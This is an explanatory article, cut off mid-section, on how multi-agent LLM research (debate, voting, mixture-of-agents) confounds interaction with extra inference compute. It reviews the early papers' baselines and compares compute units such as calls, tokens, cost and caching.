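# Compute-matched baselines and inflated claims in multi-agent LLM research

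## What are multi-agent LLM methods, and why does compute confound their results?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues a piece of text, and it answers a question by writing the text that follows it. Multi-agent LLM methods run several LLM instances, called agents, on one problem and feed one agent's output into another's input. The agents may be copies of one model or different models, and they may argue over a single answer, merge drafts or split a job into parts. The literature is young and has grown quickly. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed only debate methods and found 14 papers from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025 by their last search in July 2025.

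Papers on multi-agent methods commonly report that a team of agents answers more accurately than a single model. But the team also runs the model many more times, which can raise accuracy by itself. The gain may therefore come from the agents working together, from the extra runs, or both, and separating these effects requires a careful comparison.

### Tokens, calls, temperature and chain of thought

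Models process text in tokens, which can be characters, pieces of words or whole words. One token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. In a model call, a program sends the model input tokens (the prompt) and the model generates output tokens. Reasoning models also generate tokens that don't appear in the answer, and OpenAI bills those as output too. Inference compute is the total computation trained models use to process and generate these tokens when producing an answer.

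The model generates text by drawing each next token from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the model mostly keeps to its most probable wording, and at a high one its text varies more. Identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a program sets the temperature to anything but the default, according to Anthropic's release notes. The methods below require only that two calls with the same prompt can end in different answers.

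Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt asked for the answer directly, the model answered 27. When the prompt included a worked solution to a similar problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

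Writing out reasoning steps uses extra tokens, so the compute question arises even with one model and no agents. Wei and colleagues tested it by prompting the model to print a row of dots before its answer, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation it needed. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning at all. The row of dots was shorter than a full chain of thought, so the match was rough, but this is the right kind of control because it keeps some of the extra compute and removes the reasoning.

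### Self-consistency on one question

One arithmetic problem can illustrate the two methods that matter most for what follows. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), one of the papers that started the debate literature, includes a problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The task is to find the total number of gems. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595.

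Self-consistency means sampling one model several times independently on the same question and taking the most frequent answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. Suppose a program sends the gem question to a model in five separate calls, each asking for step-by-step reasoning, and the final answers are 595, 225, 595, 560 and 595. The program discards the reasoning, counts the answers and returns 595, which has three of the five votes. In symbols, given final answers a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the a that maximizes Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

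This method assumes that correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones reach many different answers. Wang and colleagues drew 40 outputs per question in their main experiments, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 for most of the models. They also point out that the vote needs answers a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For open-ended tasks such as essay writing, someone would first have to define when two outputs agree.

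Self-consistency is a natural baseline for methods designed around passing text between calls, because none of its calls receives text from another.

### The debate protocol of Du and colleagues

Multi-agent debate starts the same way, with each agent answering the question alone. In Du and colleagues' example, agent 1 sets up its algebra wrongly, falls back on trying values and ends at 225 gems, while agent 2 gets 595.

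The program then copies each agent's solution into the other agent's prompt, with an instruction to use it as additional information and give an updated response. Agent 2 stays at 595. Agent 1 now counts 140 rubies, but it computes the emeralds as 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 and gives a new wrong answer, 560. The program repeats the exchange with the updated solutions, and both agents give 595.

Du and colleagues ran most of their experiments with three agents, all copies of one ChatGPT model, for two rounds. The agents usually converged on a shared answer, but the protocol does not guarantee this, and a final vote settles any remaining disagreement. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) defines the procedure as one in which N agents give initial answers, revise them over T rounds, and take a majority vote on their last answers. When T = 0, the agents vote on their initial answers without any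 exchange, so majority voting is a special case of debate.

The amount of compute used depends on what counts as a "round". Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, count one exchange and the revision after it as a round. Three agents and two rounds then produce nine responses, with three initial answers and three more in each round. In general, N agents and T rounds produce N × (T + 1) responses. The illustration in the paper by Du and colleagues instead labels the initial answers "Round 1", so three agents and two rounds would produce six responses.

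### Mixtures, teams and automatic design

Mixture-of-agents merges answers instead of voting on them. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges model calls in layers. The models in the first layer, called proposers, answer the prompt independently. Each model in the next layer receives all of those answers and is told to assess them critically and combine them into one better response. A single aggregator writes the final text. The default system has three layers and six models, so one answer takes thirteen calls if the last layer holds only the aggregator. The same model can also be used for every call. Because the method merges text, it works on open-ended requests, where self-consistency has no matching answers to count. A fair baseline is harder to build for these requests.

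Role-based agent teams divide the work, as in *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), which imitates a software company. A product manager agent writes a requirements document, an architect turns it into a system design, a project manager assigns tasks, an engineer writes the code and a quality-assurance engineer writes tests. The agents pass each other structured documents through a shared pool of messages. Motger and colleagues would not count this as debate, since the agents do different subtasks and hand on results without discussing them. Feedback also complicates comparisons between such teams and a single model. MetaGPT's engineer agent runs its code, sees the errors and tries again up to three times, so the team gets feedback from running the code as well as from other agents, while a single model that writes the program once gets neither.

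In automatic multi-agent design, software searches for the roles and the workflow. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) describes a "meta agent", a language model that writes new agent systems as code. The meta agent's prompt includes an archive of earlier designs. It outlines a new idea, implements it in code, and reviews the result twice to make sure it is novel. The program then scores the design on validation questions, with up to five repair attempts if the code fails. Other systems assemble a new workflow for every question. MAS-Zero, one of six such frameworks examined in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), picks from four building blocks: chain of thought, self-consistency, self-reflection and debate. An automatically designed multi-agent system can therefore contain the single-model baseline as a component, and its total compute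 can include the search as well as the answering.

### The confound

Suppose a debate of three agents over two rounds scores higher than one response from the same model. The agents exchanged answers, but the debate also produced nine responses instead of one and ended in a vote. The comparison tests both the exchange and the extra sampling, so the score cannot show which of them raised it.

Extra sampling alone can change accuracy considerably. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 60% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer on the other 40%. If the attempts are independent, a majority vote over three of them is right 65% of the time, and a vote over nine is right 73% of the time. The vote over nine gains 13 percentage points over a single attempt, even though no agent reads another's output. (Voting lowers accuracy if the model is right only 40% of the time and always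 makes the same mistake. A vote over nine is then right just 27% of the time.) Any method that calls the model nine times and ends in a vote may get some of this gain, whatever else it does.

Comparing the multi-agent result with a vote over nine independent samples separates the two causes. Huang and colleagues tested debate along these lines, comparing self-consistency at three, six and nine responses with debate at six and nine.

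| Baseline for a nine-response debate | Responses | What differs besides the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 1 | Eight responses and a vote |
| Three independent samples and a vote | 3 | Six responses |
| Nine independent samples and a vote | 9 | Nothing in the number of responses, though debate prompts are longer |

Written as accuracies, the gain that a paper reports over a single response splits into two parts:

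debate(9) − single(1) = [debate(9) − vote(9)] + [vote(9) − single(1)]

The bracketed term, debate(9) − vote(9), is what the exchange contributes. It can be zero or negative even when the total on the left is clearly positive. Both methods generate nine responses but use six of them differently. Self-consistency counts all nine as votes, while debate counts only the last three and uses the six earlier ones as context for them. The experiment tests which use of those six responses is better.

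The middle row of the table is close to a baseline that Du and colleagues included for some tasks, in which the agents vote without debating. Choi and colleagues similarly compare debate among five agents with a vote over their five initial answers. This comparison keeps the agents the same and removes only the discussion, but it does not equalize compute. With two rounds of debate after the initial answers, the agents produce fifteen responses, while the vote uses five. The imbalance favours debate, so a debate that fails to beat the smaller vote has done quite badly, whereas one that beats it may have done so only because of the ten extra calls.

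Papers also disagree about which methods count as multi-agent. Du and colleagues list voting over independent answers under "Multi-Agent". Jwalapuram and colleagues classify the same procedure, self-consistency, as single-agent. They define a single-agent system as one sequential control loop under one model instance, and a multi-agent system as several agents that interact through a structured protocol. Voting can therefore be evidence for multi-agent methods in one paper and the baseline they have to beat in another. The important distinction is whether any agent receives another's output, not how many agents there are.

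Even someone who only wants better answers and is willing to generate nine responses has to choose between two ways of using them. Comparing nine responses with one doesn't help with that choice. Du and colleagues acknowledge that debate requires more computation than other prompting techniques. Three years later, Jwalapuram and colleagues found that comparisons in the field still rarely control for the number of calls, total cost, retries or sampled paths.

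A claim of multi-agent advantage is worth making only if it means that interacting agents get better results than the same inference compute would produce without interaction. The compute-matched baseline is the simpler method given this equal compute budget, measured in a stated unit. Self-consistency is the easiest such baseline to run, but a single model that reasons for longer is another. The choice of unit (calls, tokens, operations, time or money) can change how much compute each method gets.

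Exchange between agents could plausibly pass this test. Du and colleagues describe cases in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the debate still reached the right one, which a vote over the initial answers could not have done. But six fresh samples might also have turned up the right answer, and the same paper describes debates in which the agents settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Individual examples can't settle whether exchange helps, so both outcomes have to be counted over a whole benchmark at equal compute.

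Researchers who have matched compute disagree. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, on questions that require chaining several facts. A single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) instead matched estimated computing time, mainly on a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and found that debate and mixture-of-agents outperformed self-consistency.

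## How did the original papers come to report large gains?

The papers that introduced multi-agent methods mostly compared them with a single response. Later work repeatedly discusses five of these papers, from 2023 and 2024. Their models and scores are long out of date, but their comparisons explain why the gains looked so large.

Two of the five are the debate paper by Du and colleagues and the mixture-of-agents paper by Wang and colleagues. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more adversarial debate. One debater answers, a second is prompted to disagree, and a judge decides after each round whether to stop. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used debate to grade text, with agents in different personas discussing which of two chatbot replies is better. *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues,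 2023) built teams in which a "recruiter" agent writes descriptions of the experts a task needs. The experts then discuss the task, and an evaluator requests another attempt if the result falls short.

The table gives one headline result from each paper.

| Paper | Test set | Baseline | Multi-agent score | Compute, baseline against method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K | 77.0%, one answer | 85.0% | 1 response against 6 or 9, depending on how one counts rounds |
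| Liang and colleagues | CIAR, 200 trick arithmetic questions | 26.0%, one answer | 37.0% | 1 response against a debate with 2.46 times the tokens of one chain of thought |
| Chan and colleagues | 80 pairs of chatbot replies | 53.8% agreement with humans, one ChatGPT query | 60.0% | 1 response against 4 |
| Chen and colleagues | HumanEval, 164 programming problems | 83.5%, one GPT-4 chain of thought | 89.0% | 1 response against the team's recruiting, discussion and evaluation |
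| Wang and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2.0, 805 user instructions | 57.5%, GPT-4o | 65.1% | 1 GPT-4o response against 13 from six open models |

The gains run from 5.5 to 11 percentage points, and every baseline in the table is a single response.

### One response against many

All five papers also contain a closer control than a single response, and most of the gains shrink against it.

On GSM8K, Du and colleagues also ran a vote over three answers, which scored 81.0%. Half of the 8-point gain therefore appeared before any agent had read another's answer. The other half amounts to four questions out of 100, and the debate had at least twice as many responses to work with as the vote. (Huang and colleagues later ran the missing vote over nine answers, and it beat the debate.)

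Debate had a clearer advantage on the same paper's arithmetic task, which used problems like 12+15×21+0−3×27. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote over three answers 69.0% and the debate 81.8%. A vote over nine answers might have gained more than a vote over three, but this result is the paper's best evidence that the exchange itself helped.

Du and colleagues left out the voting baseline on their factual tasks because individual responses were hard to compare. That is true of the biographies they asked for, but another of these tasks was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where a program could have counted the letters chosen. Debate scored 71.1% on 100 of these questions and a single answer scored 63.9%, but there is no way to tell how much of the difference a vote would have produced.

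Chen and colleagues included a control called "solo", which keeps the recruiter, the evaluator and the repeated attempts but puts only one agent in the discussion. With GPT-4, solo solved 87.2% of the HumanEval problems. So 3.7 of the 5.5 points came from those other components, and 1.8 points (three problems) came from having several agents in the discussion. On a maths benchmark called MGSM, the GPT-4 group scored 95.2%, the same as one chain of thought, while solo scored 96.0%. The GPT-3.5 group also scored lower than solo on MGSM. Chen and colleagues traced roughly 10% of its errors to an agent that started with the right answer and then accepted another agent's wrong feedback. They did not see this with GPT-4.

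The mixture-of-agents paper has the most informative controls of the five. On its main benchmark, a GPT-4-based evaluator compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4 model, and the score is a length-corrected win rate. Qwen1.5-110B, the model that writes the system's final answer, wins 43.9% on its own. It wins 61.3% in a two-layer version where it merges one proposal from each of six models, and 56.7% when it instead merges six samples from a single model. About three quarters of the improvement over Qwen alone therefore doesn't require different models.

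Wang and colleagues also tried each of the six models as the only source of proposals. When all the proposals came from WizardLM, the win rate was 63.8%, higher than with all six models together, so the choice of proposer mattered more in this test than variety.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the merging itself mattered by having the aggregator pick one of the proposals instead of writing a new answer from them. Merging did significantly better. This is a good control because both versions start from the same proposals, and the result suggests that combining drafts can help on open-ended requests. But the comparison depends on how well the model can pick, so a better selector might have narrowed the gap.

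ChatEval's gains look smaller as counts. On its 80 questions, the rise in agreement with the human majority from 53.8% to 60.0% is five more matching judgments. With GPT-4, the rise was from 61.3% to 63.8%, or two judgments. Chan and colleagues also quote results for FairEval, a published method for making a single model a more reliable judge, which ChatEval beat by one judgment with each model.

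They then gave both ChatGPT agents the same role description and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell back to 53.8%, so four responses did no better than one. Chan and colleagues conclude that different personas are essential to the debate. That may be right, but the personas could also have helped without any debate. Testing this would require a vote over judgments written independently under different personas. The temperature was also 0, which left two agents with identical roles little room to disagree.

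### Weak prompts

A baseline can also be too weak because of its prompt. The 26.0% in Liang and colleagues' result is GPT-3.5's score without any chain-of-thought instruction. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised it to 28.0%, so two points of debate's gain over direct prompting could have come from that sentence alone.

A worked example in the prompt can make a much bigger difference. In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a single agent with several discussion methods, giving both sides the same prompts. They tested Du's and Liang's debate methods and their own method, CMD, which splits six agents into groups. Each agent reads full explanations from its own group but only the answers from other groups. They ran all the tests on ChatGPT-3.5, using 100 GSM8K problems, 100 commonsense questions and 460 logic problems.

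| Method | GSM8K, no example | GSM8K, worked example | Average of three tasks, no example | Average of three tasks, worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 69.0% | 83.0% | 67.4% | 75.6% |
| Du's debate, 3 agents | 78.0% | 81.0% | 71.7% | 73.9% |
| Liang's debate, 3 agents | 74.0% | 78.0% | 63.4% | 70.0% |
| CMD, 6 agents | 75.0% | 83.0% | 70.8% | 74.5% |

Du's debate led the single agent by nine points on GSM8K without the example, but trailed by two with it. The example raised the single agent's score by 14 points and the debate's by only three. The single agent gave one response per question, while the debate ran for up to three rounds.

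The logic problems show how a sparse prompt can lower a model's score. Each problem asks whether a proposition is true, false or unknown, and agents given only the question often confused "false" with "unknown". Adding a task description raised the single agent's score from 70.2% to 73.3%, and adding a format description and a worked example raised it to 76.1%. With the full prompt, CMD scored slightly higher, at 77.4%, but the other discussion methods all scored below the single agent.

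Wang and colleagues found much the same when the agents were different models. With worked examples, discussions among Bard, Gemini Pro and ChatGPT averaged 78.4% and 78.7%, and Gemini Pro alone averaged 78.6%. Without the examples, the discussions scored about two points higher than Gemini Pro alone.

Discussion may still be useful for unfamiliar tasks, where nobody may know how to write a worked example. Two of the tasks also have only 100 questions, so differences of one or two points on them mean little. But the result makes it hard to interpret any debate gain over a bare prompt, because a better prompt may produce the same gain with a fraction of the compute.

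Huang and colleagues found a more extreme case in work on self-correction, where a single model reviews and revises its own answer. Debate also involves drafting and revising, and can have the same problem. In the task, CommonGen-Hard, the model must write coherent sentences that use all of the 20 to 30 concepts it is given. The score is the share of concepts covered.

In the original experiment, by Madaan and colleagues, the first prompt did not make clear that the model had to use every concept. The feedback step then had the model find the missing concepts and add them. Coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%, which looked like successful self-correction even though the feedback step had also given the model an instruction that the first prompt lacked.

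Huang and colleagues moved that instruction to the start by asking for a paragraph that includes all of the concepts. One call then covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with the 67.0% that self-correction had reached with seven calls. Part of this rise came from a newer model, since the original first prompt scored 53.0% when they re-ran it. The new wording therefore added about 29 points. Applying self-correction after the better prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%.

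### Correct answers as a stopping signal

Two other self-correction methods that Huang and colleagues examined, RCI and Reflexion, used the benchmark's answer key to decide when to stop. The program checked each answer against the key and had the model try again only if the answer was wrong. The model therefore never revised a correct answer, so accuracy could not fall.

With the answer key, GPT-3.5 went from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Huang and colleagues then removed the key and let the model decide whether to change its answer. After two rounds it scored 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4 also fell, from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look somewhat relevant, so a prompt to look for problems makes the model more likely to switch.

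Random guessing with the answer key could have produced most of the gain on CommonSenseQA. The questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of them wrong at first. If it had guessed at random among the four remaining options, up to twice, and stopped when it hit the right one, it would have corrected half of its errors and reached 87.9%, compared with 89.7% for self-correction with the answer key.

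A user who had the answer key would not need the model. Some tasks provide a legitimate signal of whether an answer is correct, such as the unit tests that come with a programming problem, and a method may use it. The single-model baseline must then get the same signal and the same number of attempts.

### New methods on new datasets

Liang and colleagues built the CIAR dataset themselves, choosing questions because the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. One question has Alice walking up a hill at 1 metre per second and down again at 3, and asks for her average speed. The correct answer is 1.5 rather than the intuitive 2, because she spends three times as long going up as coming down.

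They also tell the second debater to disagree with the first. This instruction is more useful when first answers are usually wrong than when they are usually right, so the CIAR dataset suits the method unusually well. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since the paper's aim was to study cases where a model gets stuck on its first idea. But a gain on CIAR is weak evidence of a gain on ordinary questions.

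In the paper's own results, debate also beat chain of thought on established datasets, though mostly by less than the 9.0 points it gained on CIAR. On GSM8K the gain was 3.6 points, from 70.2% to 73.8%. On four other tests it ranged from 1.6 points, on a task about coloured objects, to 8.8, on a task about dates. The comparison on these five tests does not include a vote over repeated samples.

The CIAR results do include self-consistency, which scored 29.5%, against 37.0% for debate. The debate used 2.46 times the tokens of a single chain of thought, so a compute-matched vote would have used two or three samples. A 7.5-point gain over such a vote would be respectable. However, Liang and colleagues do not give the number of samples, and they report a temperature of 0 for their experiments. If the vote also used that temperature, its samples would have been nearly identical and voting could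 hardly have helped.

Chen and colleagues also tested their team of agents on ten tasks they wrote themselves, each needing at least two tools, such as a search engine and a code interpreter. The team completed nine, and a single agent using ReAct, a common method for tool use, completed three. This is the most striking ratio in the five papers. But in six of its seven failures, the single agent had missed a stated requirement and stopped early, and the team had an evaluator that checks for missed requirements. In one example, an agent forgot to look for games similar to the 24-point game, and the team fixed this in the next round after feedback from the evaluator. A single agent with the same evaluator might have fixed it too and would have been the natural comparison, but the paper compares the team only with ReAct.

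### What the early authors could claim

Most of these papers' claims about their own comparisons were true. Du and colleagues wrote that debate beat single-model baselines such as chain of thought and reflection, and in their tests it did. They gave every method the same starting prompt and openly stated that debate used more compute. They also suggested using debates to produce training data for the original model. The extra compute would then go mostly to training, making comparisons of compute per answer less relevant.

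Liang and colleagues compared debate with self-reflection, which they argued cannot correct a mistake the model is confident about. On CIAR, reflection scored 27.5% and used 1.83 times as many tokens as one chain of thought. Debate scored 9.5 points higher than reflection and used about a third more tokens. This is fairly good evidence that debate beats reflection on questions like these.

Counting calls can also be the wrong way to compare different models, because thirteen calls to small models may cost less than one call to a large one. Wang and colleagues built a lighter two-layer system that they describe as more cost-effective than GPT-4o, and it scored 59.3% to GPT-4o's 57.5%. Someone choosing which to pay for could reasonably act on that. However, the full open-model system's advantage depended on the test. On MT-Bench, a second benchmark graded by GPT-4, it scored 9.25 out of 10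 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 9.31.

The papers go too far in attributing the gain to the interaction. Chen and colleagues describe their system as "greater-than-the-sum-of-its-parts", but none of the headline comparisons measured the sum of the parts, meaning the same agents working separately at equal compute. The smaller controls came closer, and they already showed in 2023 that the interaction accounted for only part of the gain.

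### How the designs became a convention

Later papers copied much of this design. Motger and colleagues reviewed 141 debate studies and counted 151 distinct designs. The pattern of who talks to whom stays fixed throughout the debate in 88.7% of these designs, and every agent reads every other agent's messages in 72.2%. Agents pass on their full messages unedited in 86.1% and remember only the current debate in 94.7%. All the agents run on the same model in 81.5%.

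Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers settled on this pattern by convention and seldom tested it against alternatives. The few who did found, for example, that agents that read only some of the other agents' answers can do as well or better with less compute. A debate that loses to a simple vote may therefore be poorly designed, and its loss doesn't show that a better design would also lose. But the lack of testing also weakens the positive results, because nobody has shown which part of the standard design produces the gain.

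It also makes the results hard to compare. A debate involves about a dozen design decisions, and papers often don't report all of them. For example, the agents in many debates speak in turn, and the first speaker can sway the others towards its answer. Few studies control or report the order. Two papers may therefore test "debate" on the same benchmark and get different results for reasons that neither mentions.

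One gap the review lists is that studies rarely report accuracy together with tokens or running time, even when a design is meant to save them. Motger and colleagues propose that papers describe each debate in a standard, machine-readable form that covers the participants, their interaction and how they reach agreement. This would help with replication, but it would not fix the comparisons in the five early papers, because the form has no entry for the baseline. The entries for two studies could be identical even if one reported a gain over a single answer and the other a loss to a vote over nine answers.

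## What does it mean to give two methods equal compute?

The simplest match for a nine-response debate is a vote over nine independent samples. But the model generates each independent sample from the question alone, while debating agents also read each other's answers. The unit of compute determines whether the vote should get more samples to make up for the debate's extra input.

### One debate in several units

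Suppose a question has 200 tokens and every answer has 300. Three agents answer the question, then revise their answers for two rounds. In each round, every agent reads the question and all three latest answers.

The three initial calls use 200 input tokens each, or 600 in total. The six later calls use 200 + 3 × 300 = 1,100 input tokens each, or 6,600 in total. The debate therefore uses 7,200 input tokens and 9 × 300 = 2,700 output tokens. One independent sample uses 200 input tokens and 300 output tokens.

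If compute is measured in calls or generated tokens, the matched vote gets 9 samples. If it is measured in total tokens, the debate uses 9,900 and each sample uses 500, so the vote gets 19. If it is measured in money, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the debate costs as much as 7,200 + 5 × 2,700 = 20,700 input tokens. Each sample costs as much as 200 + 5 × 300 = 1,700, so the vote gets 12.

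The choice of compute measure can decide which method wins. For the model in the earlier voting example, which is right on 60% of its attempts, a vote is right 73% of the time with 9 samples, about 75% with 12 and about 81% with 19. A debate that scored 77% would beat the vote at equal calls or equal cost, but lose at equal total tokens.

| Unit | What it counts | Who might care | Samples in the matched vote |
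|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | Requests to the model | Users with a limit on requests | 9 |
| Generated tokens | Everything the model writes | Researchers comparing how methods use their output | 9 |
| Thinking tokens | Intermediate reasoning only | Researchers studying reasoning itself | 9 |
| Total tokens | Everything read and written | Anyone who wants a count that doesn't depend on prices | 19 |
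| Floating-point operations | Arithmetic done by the hardware | Operators, and anyone comparing models of different sizes | About 19 |
| Memory transfer | Data moved to the processors, mainly model weights | Operators of their own hardware | Depends on how many samples run together |
| Money | The bill | Customers of commercial models | 12 |
| Elapsed time | Seconds until the answer | Users who are waiting | No fixed limit if all samples run at once |

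### What the units leave out

Calls are easy to count before an experiment starts, but one call can use almost any amount of compute. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) built a strategy that produces about four responses per call. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it seemed to beat self-consistency when they counted calls, but it never beat it when both methods used the same number of tokens.

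Counting generated tokens fixes that problem but ignores the tokens that agents read, which favours debate. Counting only thinking tokens also leaves out the prompt and the final answer, so it favours teams whose agents pass each other long messages. It is a sensible choice for testing whether one chain of reasoning works better than several, though commercial interfaces do not always enforce or report thinking budgets accurately.

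A count of total tokens includes input but gives it the same weight as output. Equal weighting was closer to the pricing of some models when Wang and colleagues did their work. In August 2023, GPT-3.5's input and output cost the same, and GPT-4's output cost twice as much as its input. The vote in the example would have got 19 samples at GPT-3.5's price ratio and 15 at GPT-4's. Output now costs five times as much as input for GPT-6.2 Astra ($40 and $8 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*) and for Anthropic's current models, according to its *Pricing*.

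Prices also depend on things other than computation. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens at half, twice or three times the standard price, depending on the service tier. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate response. All the calls in a vote fit into one batch, but this debate needs three consecutive batches because each round uses the previous round's answers.

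Floating-point operations allow comparisons between models of different sizes. A token from a model with 70 billion parameters takes roughly nine times as many operations as one from a model with 8 billion, and a token count doesn't reflect this difference. *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026) estimates operations per token by adding up the main components of each layer in a model's architecture, so that it can combine the compute used by two different models. When both methods use the same model, operations are roughly proportional to total tokens.

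Operations alone are a poor guide to running time. To generate a token, the hardware also has to move the model's weights from memory to the processors, so Wunderlich and colleagues include memory transfer in their time estimates. One transfer can serve several samples generated in parallel. Nine such samples of 300 tokens need about 300 transfers, while the debate's three stages, which run in sequence, need about 900.

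Elapsed time also favours the vote, because its samples can run in parallel. With enough hardware, a vote over 9 or 90 samples takes about as long as its slowest sample, while the debate takes about three times as long as a single answer. *SRPO* (2026), which trains teams of agents, adds up tokens, calls and tool uses but treats elapsed time separately, because parallel calls overlap. *Agent Primitives* (2026) found that teams communicating in text often used two to four times as many tokens as a single agent but took four to six times as long.

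A single agent can also be slower than a team, especially if it uses tools over many turns and rereads its whole history each time. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compared a team and a single agent that both used an 8-billion-parameter model. The team made more calls, but its prompts were shorter, so it took 7.9 seconds per question while the single agent took 21.8.

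Which method uses less compute can even depend on the unit. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) compared two systems that diagnose failed software tests. The single agent used more total tokens than the multi-agent version, but it cost about half as much and took about a third of the time. Most of its extra tokens were cached input, which is cheap.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) also reports that single-agent runs used more tokens, averaging 121,000 against 63,000 for multi-agent runs. It concludes that multi-agent evaluation is not inherently more expensive. But the two groups of runs had different tasks, so these averages don't show which design would use fewer tokens on the same task.

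### Prompt caching

A provider can save the results of processing the start of a prompt, called a prefix, and reuse them when another prompt has exactly the same prefix. This saves computation as well as money. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prefix and 0.05 times the normal price to reuse it. The prefix must have at least 1,024 tokens.

In the example, the vote's 200-token question is too short to cache, so it gets no discount, but the 1,100-token debate prompts are long enough. If all three agents in a round receive identical prompts, the first call pays the storage price and the other two pay the reuse price. Reading the round's prompts then costs as much as 1,100 × 1.35 = 1,485 ordinary input tokens instead of 3,300. The debate is now cheaper, so the matched vote falls from 12 samples to 10.

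The discount depends on how the program runs the debate. Putting a different role description at the start of each agent's prompt prevents reuse. According to Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, a stored prefix becomes available only after the first response begins, so agents called at the same moment can't share it. If every debate call is billed at the storage price and none gets the discount, the matched vote rises to 13 samples.

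Caching can also favour the vote when the question is long. With a 2,000-token question and the same 300-token answers, the debate costs as much as 10 samples without caching. If only the question is cached, the debate costs as much as 12 samples, because the question is a sample's entire input but only part of the debate's.

Some interfaces can return several samples from a single prompt, and Wang and colleagues then count the input only once when calculating the price. In the original 200-token example, counting this way raises the vote's samples from 12 to 13 at equal cost and from 19 to 32 at equal total tokens. Researchers therefore have to report how they count shared input, since this can matter more than whether they match methods by money or by tokens.

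### Equal limits and equal use

Two methods with the same compute limit can use different amounts. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, compared a vote over three answers with a debate between two agents, each limited to generating 960 tokens per question. The vote allowed 320 tokens per answer, and the debate divided its allowance among seven calls, including a moderator's verdict.

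On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.3% with the vote and 43.7% with the debate. But the vote generated a median of 26 tokens across all three answers, and the debate generated 518. Hu and colleagues call their limit a "ceiling" and point out that the difference in token use confounds any result in debate's favour.

How much less compute the vote received than the debate again depends on the unit. The debate generated as many tokens as nearly 60 of these very short answers. But every call also had to read about 2,000 tokens of source text, and by Hu and colleagues' estimates the debate cost only about as much as seven single answers. Matching on generated tokens would therefore give the vote far more samples than matching on cost. The reverse was true in the earlier example, where the answers were long.

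Adding samples may not be the best use of a larger allowance here. A nine-token answer has almost no room for written reasoning, so a good baseline would also include a single agent told to reason at length.

A token limit can also lower a method's score. On GSM8K, the same model scored 83.3% with the vote and 60.7% with the debate. Each debater had 192 tokens for its first answer, while each answer in the vote had 320, so some of the debaters' solutions may not have fitted. This would be a fair result for that way of dividing 960 tokens, but weak evidence about debate with higher token limits.

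Matching actual use avoids some of these problems, but it is harder because the length of a model's output isn't known in advance. One option is to run the debate first, measure its average compute use, and choose the number of samples for the vote to match. This matches compute on average over the benchmark, but not on every question. If debates produce more text on hard questions, a vote with a fixed number of samples will get relatively little compute on those questions.

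### An early budget-aware comparison

Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy against budget instead of reporting one score. They tested seven strategies, with self-consistency as the baseline and multi-agent debate and the self-correction method Reflexion as the main comparisons. Of the other four, Plan and Solve has the model plan first, Least to Most has it break the question into smaller ones, and Progressive Hint gives it earlier answers as hints. Tree of Thoughts searches through partial solutions and has a model judge which ones to continue.

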